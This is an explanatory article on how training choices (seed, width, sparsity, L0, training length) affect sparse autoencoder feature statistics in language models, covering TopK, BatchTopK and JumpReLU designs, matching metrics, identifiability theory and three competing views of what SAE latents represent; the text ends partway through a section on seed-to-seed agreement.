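# How training choices change sparse autoencoder feature statistics in language models

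## Sparse autoencoders, their statistics and their training choices

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It expresses each internal state of the language model as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list called the dictionary. Researchers look at the text that activates each entry, describe it in words, and report figures for the dictionary as a whole: how many entries are in use, how many are active at once, how much of the model's activity they account for, and how easy they are to interpret. These figures depend on the language model, the text it processes, and the choices researchers make when training the SAE. To learn about the language model from these figures, researchers need to know how much different training choices would change them.

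### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called the activation, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A single coordinate (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to study activations one coordinate at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) builds on a proposed explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the language model itself represents. For example, the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*).

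A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a measurement along one of them picks up part of the others. This works only if each feature is rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means that the first feature is on, a negative *h* means that the second is, and zero normally means that neither is. The code fails only when both are on, which happens with probability *p*², or one token in ten thousand for *p* = 0.01. The recoverable share of each feature's variance is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.99 at *p* = 0.01 and zero at *p* = 0.5. Treating positive and negative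 values separately also matters, because a purely linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance, however rare the features are.

SAEs rely on the hypothesis that a language model's activations have this form. If they do, a dictionary that has many more directions than dimensions, and uses only a few of those directions on any token, might recover the features. Because this is a hypothesis, many researchers call a unit of the SAE a latent and keep the word feature for what the model represents, which leaves open whether a given latent matches a feature.

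### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE with *m* latents maps an activation *x* to a list of *m* non-negative numbers *z*, and maps that list back to an approximation of *x*:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{dec}$$

Each latent *j* has an encoder direction (a row of *W*enc), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction *d*ⱼ (a column of *W*dec), which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to *z*ⱼ. A latent fires on a token when its entry in *z* is above zero, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. The number of latents, *m*, is called the dictionary size or width. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both directions, but most later SAEs train the two separately.

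Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss over a large collection of activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(z) + \alpha L_{aux}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. *S* penalises dense activity, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The auxiliary term, which some recipes leave out, gives a training signal to latents that have stopped firing.

For example, suppose the input is *x* = (3, 1) and there are three latents with decoder directions *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder directions are the same as the decoder directions, every latent has an encoder bias of −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero. The pre-activations, the values before σ, are 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and −2.6 − 0.5 = −3.1. If σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then *z* = (2.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5), and the squared error is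 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. L0, the number of active latents, is 2 on this token.

### Four ways of imposing sparsity

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the original design. The penalty is λ times the sum of the entries of *z*, which in the example is 3. With λ = 1 the loss is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. An exact reconstruction, *z* = (3, 1, 0), would have no error but a penalty of 4, so the reconstruction that falls short has the lower loss. More generally, for a latent with a unit-length direction, no overlap with other active latents and a true strength *a*, the loss (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z* is lowest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. Such a latent shrinks by λ/2 when active, and its activation is zero if its true strength is below λ/2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a second weakness. Halving all the activations and doubling the decoder directions halves the penalty without changing the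 reconstruction. Training recipes prevent this by holding decoder directions at unit length or by including their length in the penalty. Because λ does not specify an L0, researchers try several values and measure the L0 that results.

**TopK** keeps the *k* largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at *k*, so no sparsity penalty is needed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models. With *k* = 1, the example keeps only the first latent, so the reconstruction is (2.5, 0) and the squared error rises to 1.25.

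**BatchTopK** applies the same rule to a batch of *n* tokens, keeping the *n* × *k* largest values in the whole batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) designed it in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* so that one token can use more latents than another. If the example has a second token, *x* = (0.8, 0), with pre-activations 0.3, −0.5 and −0.98, then TopK with *k* = 1 keeps 2.5 on the first token and 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the two largest of all six values, 2.5 and 0.5, which are both on the first token, so the second keeps none. The average is still one latent per token, but the total squared error falls from 1.5 to 1.14. After training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold so that the result for one token does not depend on the others in its batch. They estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest positive activation across batches. L0 on new text is then close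 to *k* but need not equal it.

**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Below θ the output is zero, and above it the pre-activation passes through unchanged. Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 3 when its feature is present and 1 when it is absent. ReLU can remove the false response only with an extra bias of −1, which also reduces the 3 to 2. A JumpReLU threshold of 2 removes the 1 and leaves the 3 unchanged. The sparsity penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so it does not depend on how strongly they activate. Because this number changes in jumps, its derivative with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use an approximate derivative, which is non-zero only when a pre-activation is in a narrow window around the threshold.

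TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly during training, while the other two designs control it indirectly through a coefficient. This makes it harder to compare designs at the same L0. Getting a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 32, for example, requires training several and picking the closest. Bussmann and colleagues object that an earlier comparison between designs used SAEs with clearly different L0.

### What the reported statistics count

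**L0 and firing frequency.** An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token, measured over a set of evaluation tokens. A latent's firing frequency is the share of those tokens on which it fires. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use tokens held out of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count firings over 10 million tokens of the Pile, the public text collection on which they also trained their SAEs. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so their mean is L0 divided by the width. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, the mean is 0.39%. It would be the same for any language model and any text, so only the distribution of firing frequencies across latents can carry information about either.

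With ReLU, the two tokens in the example have L0 values of 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The firing frequencies are 1, 0.5 and 0.

**Live and dead latents.** A latent is dead if it does not fire within a stated window, and live otherwise. Windows differ widely, so a count of dead latents is hard to interpret unless the window is also reported. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. During training, Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as dead after more than 20 silent batches, or about 164,000 tokens at 8,192 tokens a batch. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the window in training steps, using 100 for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral. The choice of window matters most for latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires independently on one token in a million has about an 85% chance of staying silent for 164,000 tokens and almost no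 chance of staying silent for 10 million. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, records latents that count as dead but still fire occasionally, far too rarely to be detected within the window.

**Explained variance.** This is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

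Both means are over the evaluation tokens, and *x̄* is the average activation. An SAE that always output *x̄* would score zero. In the two-token example, the mean error is 0.375 and the mean squared distance from the average is 1.46, so explained variance is 0.74. Some papers report the fraction itself as normalised mean squared error. Gao and colleagues centre each activation and scale it to unit length before computing errors, so that long and short activations count equally. Scores on such data are not comparable with scores on raw activations.

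A related metric, loss recovered, measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions. Researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure its error in predicting the next token. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as with the true activation, and 0 means they are as bad as with the activation replaced by zeros. Gao and colleagues warn that even a poor reconstruction can score high, because replacing the activation with zeros damages the predictions so much.

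The **auto-interpretability score** of a latent measures how well a short description predicts its activation on selected passages of text. A language model writes the description after reading passages on which the latent fires. In the early version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations, uses a simpler task. A judge model receives a mix of random passages and passages that activate the latent at various strengths, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy. Paulo and Belrose test each description on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, so guessing would be right half the time. An SAE's score is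 the average over the latents the researchers chose to score. A latent that never fires has no score because it supplies no examples.

**Sparse probing accuracy** measures how well a few latents predict a concept that people have labelled, such as positive sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's mean activation on texts with and without the concept. They take the *k* latents with the largest difference (*k* is 1, 2 or 5, and is unrelated to the *k* in TopK), fit a linear classifier on those alone, and report its accuracy. High accuracy at *k* = 1 means that a single latent is enough to detect the concept. Gao and colleagues use a similar method on 61 labelled datasets, but they fit a classifier to each latent separately, keep the best, and report its loss instead of its accuracy.

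### Comparing two SAEs

Latent 12 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose explain that shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change the function it computes, as long as each encoder direction moves together with its decoder direction. Any comparison therefore requires first deciding which latents correspond.

Latents are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Most studies use the decoder directions. A common threshold for calling two latents the same is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions typically fall far below this threshold. In the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small's activations, two of them typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

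There are several rules for pairing latents by similarity. Suppose latents A1 and A2 of one SAE have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent B1 of another, and both have a cosine of 0.1 with B2.

- Nearest match pairs each latent with its closest counterpart, and several may share one. A1 and A2 both go to B1, the mean similarity is 0.85, and both count as shared.
- One-to-one matching uses each counterpart once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds. A1 goes to B1 and A2 is left with B2. The mean falls to 0.5 and one latent of the two counts as shared.
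- The exclusive rule in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) accepts a pair above 0.7 only if neither latent has any other partner above 0.7. B1 has two, so nothing counts.

The example was constructed so that the rules give different results. On real SAEs, the first two tend to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained almost the same set of matched latents from both (an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1), and Paulo and Belrose report that the choice of rule hardly changed their share of matched latents. Definitions of a shared latent also differ in which directions they compare. Gerasimov and colleagues use only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose match encoder and decoder directions separately, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

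With more than two runs, one can measure how often a latent reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues take one SAE as the reference and record the share of the other runs that contain a match for each of its latents. They call a latent stable if that share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. With 95 other runs, a stable latent reappears in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most four.

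Other studies skip the threshold and report the mean similarity of the matched pairs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it for two dictionaries of equal width as

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_i |\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})|$$

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. The value is 1 when the two dictionaries contain the same directions in a different order. The absolute value means that two opposite directions also count as a match. A mean of this kind and a share above a threshold are different summaries, and one does not convert into the other. If half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the shared fraction is 50%. If every pair has 0.6, the mean is the same and the shared fraction is zero.

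All of this compares directions, and two latents can also be alike in when they fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) prefers decoder directions because they are cheap to compare and capture a latent's effect on the reconstruction. On the two GPT-2 SAEs compared there, the measures went together closely once decoder similarity exceeded 0.5, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. Nothing guarantees this. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity as

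$$\rho = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

where *h*ⱼ and *h*ₖ are the two latents' activations and E is the average over inputs. They prove that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction. Two latents may add the same direction on entirely separate tokens, or fire in step on the same tokens and add perpendicular directions.

They also propose optimal transport as an alternative to one-to-one pairing. It spreads each latent's share of the total squared activation over several counterparts, which suits feature splitting, where two or more narrower latents in one SAE cover what a single latent covers in another. Under their formula, a latent that splits evenly in two has an activation similarity of 0.71 with each half, and one that splits evenly in three has 0.58 with each third. With a cut-off of 0.7 on this measure, the halves would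 count as matches but the thirds would not.

### The recipe

The recipe is everything that a researcher decides in training an SAE, as distinct from the language model and the text.

| Choice | What it changes | Settings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The random starting weights and, in some studies, the order of the data | Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues keep the data order the same, so only the starting weights differ |
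| Width | The number of latents | About 4,000 to 65,000 in the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained; up to 16 million in Gao and colleagues |
| Sparsity | *k*, or the coefficient λ | *k* of 16, 32 and 64 in Bussmann and colleagues |
| Initialisation | The directions and biases at the start | Gao and colleagues draw random decoder directions and start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction |
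| Preprocessing | The form in which activations enter the SAE | Raw, centred, or scaled to a common length |
| Auxiliary loss | The signal that silent latents receive | Gao and colleagues fit the remaining error *x* − *x̂* with up to 512 dead latents, at a weight of 1/32 |
| Training tokens | The length of training | 500 million in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso; 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose |

To test one training choice, a researcher trains two or more SAEs that differ only in that choice, using activations from the same layer of the same frozen language model on the same text. Because the SAEs receive the same activations, any difference in their statistics must come from how they were trained.

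Some training choices are hard to change without changing something else. Doubling the width from 16,384 to 32,768 at *k* = 64 halves the mean firing frequency, from 0.39% to 0.20%; doubling *k* as well keeps the frequency the same but changes L0. Longer training usually uses more text, so when SAEs are said to be trained on "the same text", this often means the same collection rather than the same passages. A wider SAE may also be further from convergence after the same number of tokens, so Gao and colleagues compare widths both at a fixed compute budget and after training every SAE until its error stops falling.

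## Three views of what the features are

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents, and researchers disagree about what this means. On the recovery view, the language model has one set of features, a well-trained SAE finds them, and differences between SAEs are faults to fix. On the pragmatic view, an SAE is one of many useful ways to divide up the activations. On the geometric view, the structures that recur across SAEs are larger than single latents, and each SAE divides them differently.

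### The recovery view

The theory behind this view comes from sparse dictionary learning, a field older than SAEs. In the simplest case, the directions are known and an activation *x* is a weighted sum of at most *k* of them. If two different lists of coefficients, each with at most *k* non-zero entries, give the same *x*, their difference has at most 2*k* non-zero entries and produces zero. Some set of 2*k* or fewer directions must then be linearly dependent, which means that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If no such set exists, the sum is unique. The size of the smallest dependent set is called the spark. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, states that a solution with fewer than spark/2 active entries is sparser than any other. The spark is at most one more than the number of dimensions, so in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, this guarantee covers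 at most 384 active latents.

Computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers often use simpler conditions, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains. One is that every pair of directions has an absolute cosine below 1/(2*k* − 1), which guarantees that any 2*k* of them are linearly independent. At *k* = 64 the limit is 0.008, which is so strict that most pairs of random directions in GPT-2 small's activation space exceed it. Directions that fail this test can still give unambiguous sums, since random directions almost always satisfy the spark condition. But similar directions make the coefficients sensitive to small errors, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high similarity as probably unavoidable in language models.

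An SAE must also learn the directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that this problem can also have a unique answer. Suppose that the true directions satisfy the spark condition and that the data include *k* + 1 random samples of every combination of *k* directions. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most *k* active entries per sample is the true one, up to order and scale. With *k* = 1, the samples lie on separate lines through the origin, and the dictionary needs one direction on each line. With larger *k*, each combination spans a subspace, and the intersections of these subspaces determine the individual directions.

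The result applies to any learning method that reconstructs the data, but it requires a great deal of data. With 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations of active latents. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that far fewer combinations can be enough, although their bound still requires an enormous number of samples of each. The key condition is that the combinations containing a given feature have only that feature in common. Three features that appear in the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet this condition. If features 1 and 2 only ever appear together, the condition fails, and other pairs of directions in the same plane would fit the data equally well.

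Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise and for a dictionary that is too large. Suppose there are 100 features in a 10 × 10 grid, and each sample combines the features of one row or one column. A dictionary of 110 directions that fits the data closely enough must then contain approximations of at least 90 of the 100 true ones. Each surplus direction can reduce the number of guaranteed features by one in this example, and by more if each feature appears in more combinations.

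*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to TopK SAEs. Applying it requires exactly *k* active latents, almost no reconstruction error on sufficiently varied data, and an encoder that recovers any *k*-sparse list of activations from the decoder's output. The encoder condition implies the spark condition, because an encoder cannot map one output back to two different lists. TopK fixes the number of active latents, and researchers can measure the reconstruction and recovery errors. But they cannot check whether the data contain enough combinations of the true features, which are unknown. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs on real activations as evidence of consistency, without a formal guarantee. They still reject the conclusion that SAE features are merely pragmatic,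 and argue that suitable designs and training choices can make the features highly consistent.

#### Near-identifiability

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) addresses real SAEs, which have reconstruction error. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same decoder directions and activations, apart from order and sign.

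Two SAEs can learn the same directions and still use different latents for the same input. The proof uses a dictionary with directions like (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (3, 3) is 3 times the sum of the first two directions, and also about 2.24 times the sum of the last two. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore reconstruct the point equally well, using two latents each, with no active latent in common.

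To exclude such cases, they require the decoder *D* to roughly preserve lengths:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

When δ is small, two lists of activations can give similar reconstructions only if the lists are similar. For two latents whose directions have a cosine of 0.8, δ is 0.8. The list *z* = (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, but its reconstruction has a squared length of 0.4, so a large change in the activations can produce a small change in the output. The classical version of this condition covers every set of 2*k* directions. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets formed by pooling the active latents of two inputs that occur in practice, so δ can be estimated from data.

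They also make two assumptions about how latents fire. First, the combinations of active latents must vary enough that each latent is sometimes the only one two inputs share, and that any two latents sometimes appear in separate inputs with no active latents in common. Second, within each combination, the activation strengths must vary independently enough to fill a region, rather than staying in a fixed ratio. If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct every input to within an error ε, their directions and activations are the same except for order and sign, within margins that shrink to zero as ε does. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak, and replaced it.

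This theorem is about agreement between SAEs. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that an SAE meeting the conditions has found the features that generated the activations, but they point out that SAEs cannot reliably find those features if different training runs disagree.

#### Dictionaries of the wrong size

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so an SAE's width almost certainly doesn't match that number. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* addresses this problem by assuming that every activation is a sum of at most *K* out of *M* "atomic" features, whose directions satisfy a length condition like the one above. Under this assumption, if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, any dictionary with fewer than *M* latents that still reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2*K* latents on some input.

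The theory predicts that an SAE too small to be exact will still learn real features, starting with the most common. For example, even if someone with a small vocabulary sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, they do better with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" than with the single word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, they would have to combine "sidewalktree" with a second word for the missing sidewalk, so the vocabulary would be no smaller and the descriptions would be longer. The formal result covers any dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible at its width, *m*. It guarantees recovery of each feature whose frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features beyond the *m* most common. If frequencies fall as 1/rank², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the width,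 so doubling that number takes four times as many latents. In simulations, the SAEs recovered many more features than the result guarantees.

The theory makes three predictions that experiments could contradict:

- Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
- Sufficiently large SAEs contain both general features and their more specific versions.

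The last prediction allows a general latent to disappear temporarily as the number of latents grows. Suppose the true features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent available for them learns a blend that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately, and the general latent returns. This requires a suitable L0, since too few active latents also favour blends.

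#### Why training may miss the best solution

These theorems describe dictionaries that already reconstruct the data well, but gradient training may not find one, because it reduces the loss in small steps and can stop where no small step helps. Suppose the data contain three perpendicular features, A, B and C, equally common and equally strong, with one active per token. A TopK SAE with three latents and *k* = 1 could represent them perfectly. But if two latents start close to A, one of them can be selected for every A token while the other never fires, so it receives no gradient. The remaining latent has to represent both B and C. If it lies halfway between them, turning it towards B reduces the error on B by exactly as much as it increases the error on C, so training can stop there. Auxiliary losses for dead latents help with this kind of failure, but do not guarantee the best solution.

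The encoder is another obstacle, because finding the best sparse list for an activation generally requires a search, whereas a standard encoder computes its list in a single step. An SAE can therefore have good decoder directions and still activate the wrong latents. SAE errors are also far from the limit in which the theorem gives exact agreement. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the standard TopK SAE of Nelson and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.166, with inputs scaled to unit length. They suspect that optimisation explains most of the remaining disagreement between their runs, but acknowledge that their SAEs may be too small. People who hold the recovery view can treat all of these as engineering problems, but the theorems support their view only if the language model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

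### The pragmatic view

Paulo and Belrose question the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let researchers verify, for instance, that it will never lie. That hope seems to presuppose a single objective list. They propose treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead. On this account, discovering features means finding useful ways to divide the activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided further. They too attribute the disagreement between seeds to a loss with many local optima. But they had expected different optima to have more in common, and they found that SAEs diverge as they get larger, whereas proponents of the recovery view would hope for convergence.

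*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The sparsity penalty can work against atomicity. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, the combined latent gives the same reconstruction but reduces L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" breaks down into "blue" and "square".

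This does not contradict the uniqueness theorems, which assume that strengths vary independently. If one input is strongly blue and faintly square and another is the reverse, a single "blue square" direction cannot reconstruct both. The nine-latent dictionary is an exact alternative only when colour and shape always appear in the same proportion. The choice between the two views therefore depends partly on how much real features vary in strength. Since real SAEs tolerate some error, a combined latent may also be useful when the proportion is only roughly constant.

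Leask, Bussmann and their co-authors moved latents between SAEs and trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They concluded that small SAEs are incomplete and that many latents in large ones are not atomic. They have no method for finding the right width in advance, and they recommend trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

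Nelson and colleagues object that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms for the same model, both cannot be correct. On the pragmatic view, both can still be useful, for example for detecting a topic or steering the model's output. One drawback of this view is that the number of latents describes the SAE and cannot be used to count the model's features. The view is also harder to refute, because it is compatible with almost any level of agreement between SAEs short of complete and lasting convergence.

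### The geometric view

Gerasimov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a latent from one SAE may have no match in another. The second SAE may lack that information altogether, or it may represent the same region of activation space with different directions. As an example of the latter, suppose one run has three latents in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can express every point in the plane as a sum of at most two latents with non-negative activations. Yet each latent is 60° from the nearest latent in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so no latents match at the usual threshold of 0.7.

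This does not contradict the uniqueness theorems, because their conditions fail here. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a sum of two of them can be written in more than one way. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which rarely reappear individually still span similar subspaces from run to run, and they reproduced the effect in synthetic data. They present this as one mechanism behind the disagreement and do not claim it explains every unstable latent.

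*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to curved structures called manifolds, which are, roughly, smooth curves or surfaces such as circles or spheres. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a cycle, and those for colours, ages and temperatures form other smooth shapes. These shapes affect the model's output. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the output probabilities smoothly.

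Their mathematical model describes an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here *S* is the small set of concepts present, *m*ᵢ is a position on manifold *i*, and *f*ᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space. If every manifold is a single ray, the model reduces to the recovery view's sum of fixed directions with varying strengths. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to make the question precise and don't claim that language models follow it exactly.

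An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In capture, the same small group of latents spans the subspace containing the manifold and is used everywhere on it. In shattering, separate latents cover separate parts of the manifold. For the days of the week, one latent might fire near Monday and another near Thursday. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges fire together, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. In TopK SAEs trained on synthetic manifolds, a low *k* produced shattering, capture was best near *k* = 4, and higher values produced dilution.

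The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama were mostly in the diluted state. Across five designs, with L0 settings from 64 to 256, reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupied. On the manifold for years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, while others fired on years in the same decade. No single latent represented "year". Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs trained with different seeds can divide such a shape in different but equally valid ways, and that researchers should interpret groups of latents together. Decoder similarity did not identify these groups well, since latents on the same manifold can point in very different directions. Statistics on which latents fire together, or tend not to, worked better, though latents that respond to several concepts made the groups unreliable.

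The circle example also shows a limit of this argument. If two runs each place *n* evenly spaced latents around a circle centred on the origin, the angle between a latent in one run and the nearest latent in the other is at most 180°/*n*. Their cosine similarity can fall to 0.5 with three latents, but is at least 0.71 with four and 0.87 with six, so four latents are enough for the runs to match at a threshold of 0.7. For disagreement to persist as the number of latents grows, the manifold must occupy more dimensions, or each latent must mix several manifolds.

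*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* defends the recovery view by arguing that manifolds can appear because atomic features tend to fire together in certain patterns, even if their directions are unrelated. Small sets of latents reproduced the manifolds for dates and colours. Whether a manifold has one best division also depends on the data. If every angle on a circle is equally common, rotating the latents doesn't change the loss, so their final positions depend on the seed. The days of the week cluster around seven points, so training favours placing latents there.

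### What each view predicts

The three views can each be right about different latents. Common features that vary independently may be recoverable one by one, while others can be recovered only as a group. The recovery view's predictions about width come largely from published theory, and many of the other predictions are inferences from the arguments above.

| What changes | Recovery view | Pragmatic view | Geometric view |
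|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | The same latents return in a different order, with common features the most reliable. Better training removes the remaining disagreement. | Runs overlap in part. Unmatched latents can be just as useful, and some disagreement remains however good the training. | Many individual latents differ, but the unmatched ones span the same subspaces. |
| Width | Larger SAEs keep the common features and add rarer ones. General latents lost to splitting return. Well beyond the true number of features, runs differ in their surplus latents. | No width gives a final list. Larger SAEs add new latents, finer divisions and combinations. | More latents divide the same manifolds more finely. The manifolds do not change. |
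| L0 | There is a correct range. Below it, latents blend several features. | Different values suit different tasks, and none gives the true list. | Low values shatter manifolds, intermediate values can capture them, and high values dilute them. |
| Length of training | Agreement keeps rising towards complete, unless runs get stuck in poor solutions. | Agreement may rise, but levels off well short of complete. | Agreement between single latents levels off, while agreement between subspaces is higher. |

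## Agreement between runs that differ only in random seed

Researchers have no reason to prefer one random seed over another, so comparing SAEs that differ only in seed is a clean test of how much their latents depend on the training procedure. If a latent appears in one of these SAEs but not in another, its presence is partly due to chance.

Evidence before 2025 suggested that few latents were specific to one seed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained L1 SAEs with 46,080 latents on the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small and compared each latent with its nearest match in a second SAE that had a different seed. The two SAEs had similar latents, even though the new seed also changed the sample of training text. Paulo and Belrose put the fraction of shared latents at over 90% in both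 this study and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

Braun and colleagues also found an exception in "end-to-end" SAEs. The loss for these SAEs measures how much the language model's output probabilities change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and it ignores the reconstruction error. Two of these SAEs trained with different seeds had quite different latents, which suggests that many sets of latents can produce the same output. When Braun and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the activations of later layers, the two runs had similar latents. Agreement between seeds therefore depends on how tightly the loss constrains the latents, even for the same language model.

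### How much of a dictionary reappears

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer). Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents were shared under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. The similarities formed two clusters. They averaged 0.72 where the two matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 where they chose different partners.

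In Paulo and Belrose's January 2025 preprint, SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared 30% of their latents. The version published at a conference in 2026 gives the same figures. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reports about 53% for TopK SAEs that differ only in their starting weights.

Two runs aren't enough to tell whether an unmatched latent would appear in a third, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all 36 pairs of the nine. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

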